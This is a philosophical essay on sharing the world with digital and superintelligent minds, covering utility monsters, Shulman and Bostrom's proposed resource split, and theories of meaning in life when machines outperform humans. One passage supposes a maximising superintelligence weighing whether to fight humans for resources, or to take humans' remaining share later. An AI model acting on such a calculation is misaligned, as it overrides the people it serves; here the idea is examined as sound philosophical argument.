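In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked people who think we may eat animals because we are smarter whether visitors as far above us as we are above animals could eat us. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams doubts the analogy, because a meat-eater may care about the animal's absolute level of understanding rather than how far it falls below her own.

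Suppose, unrealistically, that understanding could be scored, and that a pig scores 10, a human 100 and a visitor 1,000. If a being may eat anything with a tenth of its understanding, we may eat pigs and the visitors may eat us. If any being may eat whatever scores below 50, the visitors may eat pigs, as we may, but not us. A visitor might propose moving the line to 500, but it would have to explain what happens at 500 that matters as much as whatever happens at 50, which returns us to the dispute between Buchanan and Agar.

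Williams's main point is that if visitors proposed to eat us, it would be quite crazy to debate their rights. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who would strike down a tiger that attacked him without claiming that the tiger was in the wrong. That seems a sensible attitude for someone under attack, but it doesn't help a conscientious visitor who wonders what it may eat, or the neighbours at the fire, whom nobody is attacking.

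Nozick also imagined a utility monster, which gains enormously more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. A theory that tells us to produce as much welfare as possible seems to require us to sacrifice ourselves to it, even if it has no special moral status. Nozick took this as an objection to utilitarianism.

Torres (2014), in *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, assumes that right actions maximise total happiness on Earth, and that one superintelligence could be happier than all human beings together. On these assumptions, utilitarians should let such a mind torture and kill people if it took enough pleasure in doing so, or make paperclips out of our atoms if its happiness came from that. Torres compares this to the way we build houses without asking the worms for permission.

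The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but many readers will take it as a reason to reject the first assumption. The second is also less certain than Torres allows. A great intellect doesn't have to come with a great capacity for happiness, just as the brilliant sister doesn't have to enjoy her breakfast more than the slower one. And the monster's interests take priority only if we may add up benefits to different beings, which Korsgaard's strict version of tethered value forbids.

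### How a digital mind could get more from less

Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a utility monster whose single life was millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives, but he had no such difficulty imagining millions of lives. Shulman and Bostrom argue that numbers are only one of many ways in which digital minds could benefit more than we do from the same resources.

Some of these involve energy use and speed. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which gives 120 months of life instead of one. A mind on faster hardware might also fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year.

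Others concern how good each moment is. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal adds nearly as much to them. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, they could build a mind that wanted only for at least fourteen stars to exist, and it would be satisfied for as long as the universe stayed roughly as it is.

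Few people would give up their dinner for that last mind, which makes it a useful warning. Shulman and Bostrom say that some theories of welfare exclude unreasonable preferences, though they think designers could build minds that meet most such requirements. They also admit that comparing the strength of different minds' preferences is difficult. Multiplying all the numbers that represent a mind's preferences by a million changes none of its choices, so its choices alone can't show that it wants things a million times as much as we do.

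*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds might outweigh us: each might have more at stake than a human, or there might be many more of them. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but count fast copying as a way to become one. The distinction matters if neighbours can save only a doctor or a digital mind from a fire. If the digital mind's only advantage is that a billion others like it exist, it has no more to lose than the doctor, and the neighbours could fairly toss a coin. When a government divides up a budget, however, those numbers matter because the digital minds' combined claims could outweigh ours.

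Digital minds would be a problem even for people who are not utilitarians. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to everyone, human or digital. If digital minds can copy themselves in minutes, the payment soon falls below what a human needs to live, though a digital mind may still manage on it. If each also had an equal vote, the digital majority would control the budget.

Humans could try to favour their own kind, much as states spend more on their own poor than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have often defended oppression in such terms. They add that favouring one's own community might not mean favouring humans, because people may have closer ties to the digital minds they work with than to strangers on the other side of the world.

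### Dividing ten thousand units

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 units of resources, and that each unit produces 1 unit of welfare if humans have it and 1,000 if super-beneficiaries do.

| Rule | Units for humans | Units for newcomers | Total welfare | Shortfall from the maximum |
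|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | none |
| Reserve one unit for humans | 1 | 9,999 | 9,999,001 | about 0.01% |
| Equal shares per head, with 999 newcomers to each human | 10 | 9,990 | 9,990,010 | about 0.1% |
| Equal shares for the two groups | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,005,000 | about 50% |
| Everything to humans | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 99.9% |

Maximising total welfare leaves humans with nothing, even though it counts their welfare the same as everyone else's. Equal rights give very different results depending on whether groups or individuals hold them. If shares are equal per head, humans get less as the newcomers multiply. With a million newcomers to each human, the human share would be about a hundredth of a unit, so humans would do much better with the one unit reserved for them.

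Reserving that unit for humans leaves the newcomers with almost as much as before. But on these figures, humans get only 1 unit of welfare when they could have had 10,000. Shulman and Bostrom nevertheless think that humans might find the compromise at least 90% as desirable as having everything, because they assume that digital minds will make the world astronomically richer and that beyond a certain point more resources do little for human beings. This means the first unit must be worth far more to humans than the rest, whereas the table values every unit equally.

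How well humans fare under this compromise depends on how much there is to divide. In a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, 0.01% is ten million stars, and it is hard to think what else people would want. But 0.01% of the Earth's land surface is about 15,000 square kilometres, not much more than Northern Ireland, for some eight billion people. Humans sacrifice little under the compromise only once the wealth exists, so it offers little guidance for the years before that.

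The compromise must also take little from the newcomers by their own standards. A strict maximiser could object that 0.01% is only a share, and that giving humans the unit destroys 999 units of welfare. If the total is astronomical, that loss might be greater than all the happiness in human history. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such a maximiser still has reasons to agree, because it might be wrong about ethics and might lose a fight. If losing would leave everything with humans, fighting for the last unit raises the expected total only when the chance of winning is above 99.99%. Humans who would get 90% of what they want from the compromise, and nothing if they fought and lost, should fight only if their own chance of winning is above 90%. Both sides therefore have good reason to settle while neither is sure of winning, though a mind far more powerful than ours might be very sure that it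 would win.

The loss also grows if others ask for the same treatment. Shulman and Bostrom expect newer digital minds to make older ones obsolete, and the older ones might want a reserve too. If a hundred such groups each kept one unit and benefited from it no more than humans do, the loss would be about 1%.

Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement is harder to maintain than to describe. After the division, a maximiser could still add 999 to the total at any time by taking the last unit from the humans, so it would need a reason other than the total to leave them alone.

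## Whether a life can be meaningful whatever anyone thinks of it

Humans might keep their moral status and a comfortable share of the universe's resources and still feel that their lives had become pointless. Whether they would be right depends on what makes a life meaningful. Most philosophers who write about this think that meaning is valuable for its own sake and that a life can have more or less of it, but they disagree about what it consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the subject became a distinct field of English-language analytic philosophy only in the 1980s or so.

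The philosopher Thaddeus Metz wrote one of the field's main books, *Meaning in Life* (2013). He summarizes it at the start of the collection *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (Morioka 2015), where he concludes that no single definition covers everything philosophers mean by "meaning." They use the word for several related ideas: pursuing purposes, connecting with something beyond oneself, deserving admiration or esteem, and having a life that makes a good story.

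### Meaning, happiness and morality

A meaningful life doesn't have to be a happy one. Van Gogh is a common example, and Evers, in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, notes that people who call his life meaningful don't seem to be thinking about his moral qualities either. A mouse's life can go very well for the mouse, but it would be odd to find it inspiring. (Evers isn't certain even of this, since a mouse that makes good use of its abilities may deserve some credit.)

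Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, starts from everyday motives. She visits her brother in hospital, though the room is drab and he is irritable and in pain, and she stays up all night sewing her daughter's butterfly costume. She does these things out of love. She doesn't think they are good for her, morally required, or the best she could do for the world. People can love philosophy or a garden in a similar way. Wolf thinks we misunderstand ourselves if we sort all our reasons into self-interest and duty. In her view, being open to reasons of love is central to our ability to live meaningful lives.

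People also ask about the meaning *of* life, by which they usually mean whether human existence as a whole has a purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this from the question of meaning *in* a life, and Metz discusses only the second. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. A midwife's life could be worthy of esteem even if the human race exists by accident. If the human race did have a purpose, someone who spent seventy years ignoring it might still have a meaningless life.

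Metz thinks both a whole life and its parts can have meaning. Finding a cure for cancer, for example, is meaningful in itself. In the film *Groundhog Day*, Bill Murray's character relives one day over and over and learns to fill it with worthwhile activities. If he repeated that excellent day until he died, his life would seem less meaningful than if he had moved on to other things. Hasko von Kriegstein, who discusses these examples in the same collection, thinks we can explain them without supposing that whole lives have a meaning of their own. How the parts of a life are related may add meaning to the parts themselves, for instance when someone learns from a mistake.

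The valley doctor wondered whether her past thirty years would keep their meaning. Metz thinks a life that gets better is more meaningful than one that deteriorates, so an empty old age might make her life as a whole less meaningful, though not the births she attended. Von Kriegstein offers her a little less reassurance, because if the meaning of one part of a life depends on how it relates to the other parts, later years might affect the meaning of earlier ones.

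### Purposes that someone else assigns

On a very old account, a life has meaning if it fulfils the purpose that a higher being, usually God, has for it. Metz calls this the purpose theory. He objects that if only God can give our lives meaning, God must be very different from anything in nature, presumably outside time and without parts. But acting for a purpose seems to take time and involve distinct steps, so it is hard to see how such a being could have purposes.

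Metz also thinks many believers hold inconsistent views. They claim to know that some lives are meaningful, but say they only have faith that God exists. If meaning requires God, they can't know that any life is meaningful without knowing that God exists. A believer could avoid this by saying she has only faith in both, though most people feel surer than that about the lives they admire.

Mother Teresa, Einstein and John Coltrane seem to have had meaningful lives even if the universe is purely material. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) reports that many believers accept this and claim only that a much greater meaning is possible with God. Metz (2019) treats "extreme supernaturalism", the view that no life has meaning without God or a soul, as one of four positions.

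Thomas Nagel described a different problem in *The Absurd* (1971). Suppose we learned that other creatures were raising us for food, and had even bred the human race for this purpose. Nagel thinks this would not give our lives meaning, for two reasons. We still wouldn't know whether those creatures' lives had any significance. And although our role might make our lives meaningful to them, it is unclear how it could make them meaningful to us. Evers takes this to show that a purpose can't answer our worries about meaning unless we can recognise it as valuable.

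A superintelligence couldn't make our lives meaningful just by giving us a role either. Imagine the newcomers in the valley notice a man with nothing to do and ask him to count the blades of grass in the high meadow. If the count helps them see how the meadow is recovering from a drought, his work is useful, and it would have been just as useful had he thought of it himself. If they only want to keep him busy, their asking doesn't make the count worth doing, and he might be insulted to find out why they asked.

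A purpose theorist can answer that God is unlike creatures who raise humans for food. God is perfectly good, so his purposes are worth serving, and they suit the creatures he made. Nagel notes that believers expect to share in God's glory, whereas a chicken has no share in the glory of coq au vin.

This reply answers the cutlets example, but it gives up the idea that being assigned a purpose is enough to make a life meaningful. On this view, God's plan differs from the breeders' because it is good and we can share in it. We then face Socrates' question to Euthyphro again, because if God chose the purpose for its worth, it had that worth before he chose it. A believer might reply that God's own nature is the standard of worth, so there is no standard apart from him. That may save the purpose theory when God assigns the purpose, but not when a superintelligence does, unless someone can explain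 why the superintelligence's nature should be a standard of worth.

Evers suggests that people care about God partly because they want to matter to someone, which may explain part of the appeal of a divine purpose. A stronger mind could meet that wish if it were fond of us, as a friend can, without giving us a purpose.

### Sisyphus gets what he wants

In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. The American philosopher Richard Taylor changed the story in *Good and Evil* (1970). In his version, as Wolf retells it, the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thinks this turns a dreadful existence into an exceptionally good one. On a subjective account like his, a life is meaningful because the person living it cares about what she is doing.

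Wolf agrees that fulfilment is a great good, distinct from pleasure. Riding a roller coaster or eating a hot fudge sundae is pleasant but not fulfilling, while writing a book or caring for a sick friend can be fulfilling despite a lot of stress. Someone with a good job and a loving family who still feels that something is missing may well need to find something she loves.

It is harder to believe that it makes no difference *what* she loves. Evers quotes Metz's list of things that, on the subjective account, could make a life meaningful if somebody wanted them enough. They include keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head, collecting bottle tops, and recounting the tiles on the bathroom floor. Rawls gives a similar example of a man who spends his life counting blades of grass.

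Wolf even doubts that the gods do Sisyphus a favour by giving him a drug that makes stone rolling fulfilling. She can think of only two ways it could work. Either the drug makes him see something in stone rolling that isn't there, or it dulls his mind so much that he no longer notices how futile the task is. Both would leave him worse off in at least one respect.

Taylor's defenders can suggest a third possibility, that Sisyphus knows his work is futile and loves it anyway, as people love whistling. Wolf would probably call this pleasure, because she thinks that finding something fulfilling involves seeing it as good independently of oneself. But if Sisyphus is completely absorbed, never bored and wants nothing else, Taylor doesn't need the word "fulfilment". Wolf raises a harder problem for Taylor when she remarks that even people who would rather be a happy Sisyphus than an unhappy one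 may agree that it is better still not to be Sisyphus. It is hard to see why that would be better if nothing is missing from the happy Sisyphus's life.

### Directing reason at what is fundamental

Metz thinks a life is meaningful to the extent that someone uses her reason in a sophisticated way and directs it at fundamental conditions of human existence. A condition is fundamental if it explains much else, as being H2O explains much about water. Space-time and gravity are fundamental to our environment. Communication and labour are fundamental to the development of our species, and character is fundamental to how a particular person lives. We can engage with these conditions by discovering, protecting or showing respect for them. The fuller formula in *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life* adds that the person must not violate certain moral constraints.

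Metz wants a single principle to explain why generosity, enquiry and creativity all seem to make lives meaningful. His principle works well for Darwin, who discovered something that explains a great deal about every living thing. It also explains why enthusiasm adds no meaning to the lives of Sisyphus and the grass counter. Neither task requires much reason, and little else in human life depends on where a stone is or how many blades of grass a lawn has.

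Iddo Landau objects that Metz's theory is too narrow, because it excludes many things that can make lives meaningful. He finds it unclear how much else a condition has to explain before it counts as fundamental. He also suspects that Metz's examples of meaningful lives rely more on good consequences than Metz would like.

Quieter lives seem to support Landau. A woman who brings up her orphaned nephew may never think about the fundamental conditions of human existence, yet few people would say her life lacks meaning. Metz could say that she helps to form the boy's character, which will explain much of his life. But if that is enough, almost any lasting kindness is directed at something fundamental, and the principle does little to help us identify especially meaningful lives.

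### Attraction and attractiveness

Wolf argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". On her account, a person must love something worthy of love and be able to do something about it, such as create or protect it.

Wolf thinks love and worth must be connected for a life to be meaningful. She imagines that Sisyphus's rolling stone happens to frighten off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community and spread disease. He is perfectly fulfilled and does a lot of good, but he neither knows nor cares about the vultures. Wolf doesn't think this good makes his life more meaningful, because the worth of what he does isn't part of what attracts him to it. Aaron Smuts, whose view Evers discusses, thinks a life is meaningful if the world is better off because of it, so on his view frightening off the vultures makes Sisyphus's life meaningful. Metz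 can agree with Wolf, since Sisyphus isn't using his reason to protect anybody.

Even counting blades of grass may have a little value, because it adds a tiny bit to what people know. Wolf considers a similar case, a man who copies out the whole of *War and Peace* by hand. Another copy of the novel may have some value, but not enough to justify spending most of a lifetime on it, especially when he could have done many other things. So an activity has to be worth roughly the devotion someone gives it.

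A bored person who does great good is a harder case for Wolf. An engineer might keep a large city's water clean for forty years and know that thousands of people would have died without her work, yet find it boring and take no pride in it. Wolf mentions assembly-line workers and conscripted soldiers who know that what they do is valuable and still reasonably feel that their lives lack meaning. She thinks it unclear whether work like this adds any meaning to their lives.

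The engineer's complaint is reasonable, but I doubt that her life is meaningless. Her colleagues wouldn't call it meaningless at her funeral, even if they learned from her diary that she had hated every meeting. They would probably wish, for her sake, that she had enjoyed the work more. This suggests that her life had some meaning and would have had more if she had cared about the work. Wolf could accept this without giving up much, since she could still explain what the engineer was missing. Wolf herself says that Tolstoy had done much that made his life meaningful even when he could no longer see any value in his books, though he had presumably cared about them while writing them.

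Sisyphus is also a problem for purpose theorists, because the gods assigned him the stone. If doing what a higher being assigns were enough to make a life meaningful, even the original, miserable Sisyphus would have a meaningful life.

| Account | Contented Sisyphus | Bored engineer | Happy grass counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose theory | Meaningful if any assigned purpose will do, but not if the purpose must also be good | Meaningful if a higher being intends her to do this work | Meaningless, unless a higher being wants the grass counted |
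| Subjective (Taylor) | Very meaningful | Meaningless | Very meaningful |
| Objective (Metz) | Meaningless | Meaningful, since she uses her reason to protect what much of the city's life depends on | Meaningless |
| Hybrid (Wolf) | Meaningless | Little meaning or none | Little meaning or none |

### Nagel on the absurd

Nagel thought that human life is absurd in a way that no worthwhile project can change. People often attribute this to how small and short-lived we are. Kahane quotes Nagel's remark that thoughts about our "minuteness and brevity" seem closely connected with the sense that life is meaningless, though it isn't clear how. In *The Absurd*, Nagel argues that our size and lifespan can't be the explanation. If a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one would be absurd for eternity, and we would be no less absurd if we filled the universe. He also answers the claim that nothing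 we do now will matter in a million years. If distance in time has that effect, nothing that is true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then.

Wolf also says that if people are upset because they can't make a big and lasting splash in the universe, they will just have to get over it.

Ordinary absurdity, in Nagel's view, is a conspicuous mismatch between what somebody aspires to and how things really are. A man declares his love over the telephone and finds that he has been talking to a recorded announcement. Nagel thinks that human life contains a mismatch like this one. Written out as premises, his argument is:

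1. We can't help taking our lives seriously, and we put great effort into living them.
2. We can also step back and watch ourselves as we might watch an ant struggling up a heap of sand.
3. When we do, we see that all our reasons rest on things we take for granted and can't defend without arguing in a circle.
4. We go on taking our lives seriously anyway.
5. So our seriousness doesn't match what we can see about it, and our lives are absurd.

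A mouse's life isn't absurd, because a mouse can't step back from it. Taking part in something larger, such as the progress of science or the glory of God, doesn't remove the absurdity from our lives, because we can step back from that too. A superintelligence that took its goals seriously and could step back from them would be in the same position as we are, however powerful it was, and its arrival wouldn't make our lives more absurd.

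The third step is the obvious one to dispute. When someone steps back, she either keeps some of her values or sets them all aside. If she still cares about suffering, she can see from any distance that clean water is worth having. If she sets all her values aside, she will find no reason to do anything, but she hasn't learnt anything about her life, just as someone who shuts her eyes hasn't learnt that the room is dark. Wolf agrees with Nagel that people tend to look at themselves from outside. She thinks this is one reason they want to do things of independent worth, because even an impartial observer wouldn't find a life spent on such things pointless.

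Nagel can reply that he never claimed to have learnt that nothing matters. He compares absurdity with philosophical scepticism. Someone who realises that she can't prove she isn't dreaming still gets up and goes to work, though her confidence may now feel a little odd to her. Absurdity requires only that we can't remove the doubt about whether anything matters, and that we carry on as if we had. That seems true of us, but it is a milder condition than the word suggests. Nagel recommends responding to it with irony rather than despair.

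### Meaningful to whom?

When people ask whether human life has meaning, the philosopher Simon Blackburn asks "To whom?", as Hughes reports. Each of the four accounts makes meaning independent of some observers:

- On the purpose theory, the source of meaning is a higher being's intentions, so it doesn't depend on what any human thinks. If the purpose must also be good, meaning depends on whatever makes purposes good as well.
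- On the subjective account, meaning comes from the attitudes of the person whose life it is and from nobody else's. A superintelligence's contempt can't reduce it, but a long depression can.
- On Metz's account, meaning depends neither on how the person feels about her life nor on what her neighbours think of it.
- On Wolf's account, the person's own love is necessary for meaning, but it isn't sufficient, because she may love something worthless.

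The last two accounts leave open where the worth of an activity comes from. Wolf says this worth has to be independent of the person doing the activity in two ways. First, the activity can't be good only for that person, as eating fine chocolates is. Its value needn't be impersonal, since helping a neighbour is good for the neighbour, but Wolf also counts activities like preserving a beautiful place, which may not benefit anyone in an obvious way. Second, the activity can't be worthwhile simply because the person thinks it is. A cult member may be wrong to think that obeying his leader is worthwhile, and Bob Dylan's mother would have been wrong to think he was wasting his time playing guitar.

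Neither condition amounts to full realism. Wolf says that even if value depends on the needs and capacities of conscious beings, one person, or everyone, can still be mistaken about it. But she isn't satisfied with any account of where the standard comes from. A community's agreement isn't enough, because if one person can be wrong, so can five thousand. An ideal observer doesn't settle it for her either. If the observer's approval *makes* things valuable, she asks why an imaginary person's approval should do this when a real person's doesn't. If it only tracks their value, we still don't know what value is. Wolf calls this an unsolved problem.

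Evers argues that we don't need to settle whether meaning depends on anyone's attitudes before we can say that a man who spends his life counting grass has a meaningless life. J. J. C. Smart was a utilitarian, although he thought that moral judgements express attitudes. Similarly, someone can hold that a meaningful life has to do some good in the world, and that this standard comes from her own attitudes. Counting grass doesn't meet her standard, whether or not the man is happy.

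One might object that if standards come from attitudes, the grass counter speaks truly when he calls his life meaningful, because he is applying his own standards. Evers answers that some subjectivist theories, including Smart's kind, don't imply this. Even on those that do, it can be natural to answer "No", because we are interested in how his values compare with ours. Similarly, if one person says that he wonders whether the keys are in the car, another can answer, "No, Beth has them in her pocket", without denying that he wonders.

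Wolf also points out that people sometimes come to think that something they have pursued eagerly for years is empty. Evers says that they are judging their old standards by their new ones. This seems right but incomplete, because they may suspect that their new standards are mistaken too. An idealised subjectivist can explain that suspicion as the thought that they might judge differently if they knew more. Only a realist can add that everybody might still be wrong even if they were fully informed and coherent, and Wolf's examples don't require that claim.

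Another objection to requiring objective values is that, if there aren't any, Darwin and Einstein had meaningless lives. Evers, who thinks there aren't any, finds it much easier to believe that meaning doesn't require them. Many people also think that creating beauty can make a life meaningful, and beauty is one of the values that seem least likely to be independent of human responses. Metz accepts that what is beautiful depends partly on human beings, but he still wants it to be the same for all of us. Evers doubts that people's tastes are similar enough for that. According to Wolf's summary in *Life, meaning of* (1998), David Wiggins also looked for an account of value that is neither subjective nor independent of the human point of view. *Fitting Fulfilment* (2018) asks whether Wolf needs objective attractiveness, or whether *rational* attractiveness would do.

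So Wolf needs a standard that a person can be wrong about, but it need not hold for every possible mind. If the standard is a human one, stronger minds might use a different standard and find nothing worthwhile in the doctor's work, but that would not show that she was mistaken about her own life.

Wolf connects meaning with how a life looks from outside, including to an imaginable nonhuman observer. But she asks whether others could *appropriately* appreciate the life, not whether they do. A lonely inventor's work may be good even if nobody approves of it yet. Wolf imagines Fred Astaire's father wishing his son would quit dancing and get a real job. A superintelligence that watched the doctor for a year and saw no point in what she did might be making the same mistake as Astaire's father.

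## What becomes of achievement and purpose when others do everything better

A superintelligence can't make the doctor's work pointless by thinking little of it, but it might do so by taking the work over. How much she has lost now that the newcomers treat her patients depends on why she practised medicine:

- She was the best doctor in the valley and was proud of it. She stopped being the best on the day the newcomers arrived.
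- She hoped to be the first to explain a fever that turns up in the valley every few winters. The newcomers will probably explain it before she does.
- Her patients needed her, and now they don't.
- She enjoyed the work, such as listening to a chest and working out what was wrong. She can still do this if anyone lets her.

Before giving any of these reasons, she would probably have said that she wanted her patients to get well. The newcomers haven't taken that reason from her, since her patients now do get well.

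In *Challenging Utopia*, Sharpe (2023) distinguishes a task's product value, which lies in its outcome, from its process value, which lies in doing it. Building a sandcastle has only process value, taking out the rubbish usually has only product value, and cooking can have both. Stronger minds could produce the outcomes we need and leave us the activities we value doing. But the two kinds of value can be hard to separate. A surgeon may love operating, yet few surgeons would still love it if they knew their patients would do better without them.

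### Being first

Harvey Lederman grew up in a house where scientists were heroes, so his essay begins with discovery, which he compares to polar exploration. Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Scott, who arrived a month later, was devastated to see Amundsen's flag. Nobody can be the first to discover a place or a theorem that someone else has already discovered. If machines find everything worth finding, humans can no longer devote their lives to discovery.

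Lederman now thinks this matters less than he once believed. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think less of Fleming's life, because he relieved a great deal of human suffering and the aliens didn't. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, whether that is the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the solution to a practical problem.

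The example shows that Fleming didn't need to be first in the universe, but it is less reassuring for future scientists. If every chemist in London had already been selling penicillin in 1928, his discovery would have saved nobody. Machines that make a discovery first will presumably also put it to use first, so a human who makes it later keeps the joy and the understanding but loses most of the consequences.

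Some people also care about being first for its own sake. An Everest climber told Lederman that mountaineers generally agree that doing something first is very special. A physicist who commented on the essay explores deep caves, which he considers the last places on Earth where humans can chart the unknown. If AI made him obsolete as a physicist, he might explore caves full-time, at least until robots could climb well enough to do it.

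### Being needed

Lederman is more certain about service. He thinks it is good in itself, but nobody could provide it if machines had already met every important need. Those he calls hardline pessimists think nothing could make up for this loss.

His first reply is that most work is bad for the people who do it. In 2021, Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post titled "Lying Flat is Justice". He had quit his job, cycled to Tibet and back, and started reading philosophy and doing as he pleased. Many overworked young Chinese people wanted to do the same. His second reply is that it would be a strange kind of narcissism to lament the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

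The young Karl Marx might have sided with the pessimists. On Lederman's reading of his 1844 notebooks, people fully realise their nature by producing things that others need, so the end of needed work would in a way be the end of humanity. The philosopher Brian Leiter disagrees in *On dreading the AI future* (Leiter Reports, 2025). He says that for Marx, free work is work we want to do rather than work we must do to meet material needs. Machines that took over the necessary labour could then create the first humane society in history, provided their owners didn't use them only to enrich the rich. Lederman answered with a passage in which Marx describes the enjoyment of having satisfied another person's need. Leiter replied that this view plays no significant role in Marx's later work and is less plausible than the view about freedom.

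Leiter's reading of Marx is more useful to a potter than to a doctor. A potter can still make bowls when nobody needs them, but a doctor can't treat people who are already well.

The charge of narcissism is fair if someone would rather keep the disease than lose her work, but not if she is glad the disease is gone and still misses the work. Lederman feels something like this, and compares it to the slow death of the dialects in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. The dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts and for chestnuts dried on a grate, and every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people drive up too fast to name the places. The old people grieve for what is being lost, but they don't want to go back fifty years, to a time when they were less sure of a meal. Such grief is reasonable even when the change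 is for the better overall.

Lederman also suspects that he and Marx would regret a world without work partly because of how they grew up. That alone is weak evidence that the regret is mistaken, since most of us also learned as children that cruelty is wrong. His stronger point is that family, friendship and new works of art could be worth more than what we lose.

Other people dread the good outcome for less specific reasons. They like writing, explaining things, taking pride in their skills and being of some use to their friends, and they expect powerful processes beyond their control to replace all of these at once. They doubt that the replacements will be good or that the change can be reversed. Optimists compare this to having to move to a new city, which can be an adventure. Whether it is one depends on the person and on whether she can move back.

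### An argument from contributions

*Does meaning require authorship?*, a short essay about what humans will do once AI drives science and the economy, puts the fear in terms of causes. A teacher wants to shape the next generation, and a doctor wants to save lives. They don't just want these things to happen. The fear is that humans will become the audience of history and stop being its authors. One can turn this into an argument:

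1. A human life has meaning only if it contributes something valuable that would not have come about without it.
2. Once stronger minds exist, everything valuable that a human could contribute will come about without her.
3. So once stronger minds exist, human lives have no meaning.

The opening premise sets a high standard, since someone else could often have done even important work. In 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent Darwin an essay setting out natural selection, which Wallace had worked out independently. If Darwin had died young, biologists would probably have had the theory at about the same time. Most city doctors took a place at medical school that another capable student would have filled. In his Astral Codex Ten review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), Scott Alexander considers increasingly strict requirements someone might set for a purposeful life, ending with a unique contribution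 that affects many people. He points out that most of us don't meet that requirement now.

A defender could fall back on the weaker premise that a contribution counts as long as the person really makes it, even if someone else was ready to. When one of two lifeguards pulls a child out of the water, the rescue is hers even though her colleague would have done it a few seconds later.

But this doesn't justify the doctor in continuing to practice. The newcomers would treat her patients better than she does, so if she insists on treating them herself, she makes them worse off. A lifeguard who pushed a stronger swimmer aside to make the rescue herself would have little to be proud of. The doctor's life can be meaningful even if she is replaceable, but standing in the way of better care is a more serious problem, and she will have to find her purpose elsewhere.

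Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning gives the opening premise some support. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) reports that Bostrom concedes that, on this theory, people whose efforts were entirely redundant would lack a crucial ingredient of meaning, because they would no longer produce anything of value. Bostrom asks why it shouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things around us, which people would have more opportunity to do in his utopia than they have now. Hammerton replies that Bostrom has described one plausible theory on which such lives are meaningful, but hasn't systematically defended it against its rivals.

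Most people's judgements about actual lives seem to fall between the two. A woman who spends her last bedridden year loving her grandchildren and her garden doesn't seem to be wasting it. It would be harder to say the same of someone who had spent her whole life only appreciating things when she could have helped.

### What nobody can do for you

*Deep Utopia* imagines a world in which stronger minds could make every contribution, to test the claim that they would. Bostrom calls this world "post-instrumental" because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He distinguishes it from the end of paid work. Someone without a job can still go running to get fit or study to learn Greek. In a post-instrumental world, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept, and a machine could edit her brain so that she knew Greek.

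In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the squishy parts together. If we no longer had to earn rent or brush our teeth, it isn't obvious what would give our lives shape.

Part of his answer is that people can't delegate some things. If Anna cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wishes that Anna herself would do something, a machine can't do it for her. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. If the speaker hands the job to an AI, the couple may be disappointed even if the speech is very good. Many traditions work the same way, since a community hasn't really kept up its rituals if robots perform them.

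Alexander finds some of this gimmicky. Anna could give Ben a reason to climb Everest by promising to be miserable unless he does. That is uncomfortably close to the newcomers finding a bored man some grass to count. The couple at the wedding are different because they want to hear what their friend has to say about them, and aren't trying to keep the friend busy. So the second premise fails at least where people value something *because* a particular person does it, and didn't form that wish just to give the person a purpose.

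Parenthood is the most important test. Bostrom suggests that if a robot would be endlessly patient with your child and you would sometimes snap, it would be selfish to get in the way. One commenter on Lederman's essay asks whether you should give up your children if the greatest parent in history moved in next door. You obviously shouldn't, partly because your children want *you*. A bedtime story from their father is different from the same story read more expressively by the neighbour.

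This doesn't protect everything parents do, however. If the machine can tell meningitis from a cold and the father can't, he should let it examine the child. Lederman roughly agrees. He thinks that many of the needs parents meet are small, and that the value of helping one another might outweigh a robot's ability to do it better. The parents' advantage also depends on what children go on wanting, and it may shrink if they grow up with machines they love as much as their parents.

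The same worry arises in friendships between adults. One of Greenberg's friends told him that she still preferred to talk through her problems with him, but would rather talk to an AI than to some of her other friends. He wondered whether he would be next. A commenter on the essay, who once worked in an old people's home, says that nothing beats a human touch. Lederman shares the intuition but finds it hard to explain why it should matter that a companion isn't human if it really had the whole range of feelings, including conscious ones.

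Perhaps what matters in a friendship is having a history together. Two women who have been friends since school can't replace each other with anyone, human or not, however charming the newcomer is. But this protects only the friendships that people already have. Someone who moves to a new town has no history with anybody there, and she might befriend a machine instead.

### Games and proofs

If games can make a life meaningful, they are the clearest counterexample to the premise that meaning requires contributing something that is needed. The philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, and a climber can already hire a helicopter to skip most of the climb, but neither would then have done what she set out to do. Bostrom calls goals like these artificial purposes, and Lederman counts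 Amundsen's and Scott's journeys to the South Pole among them.

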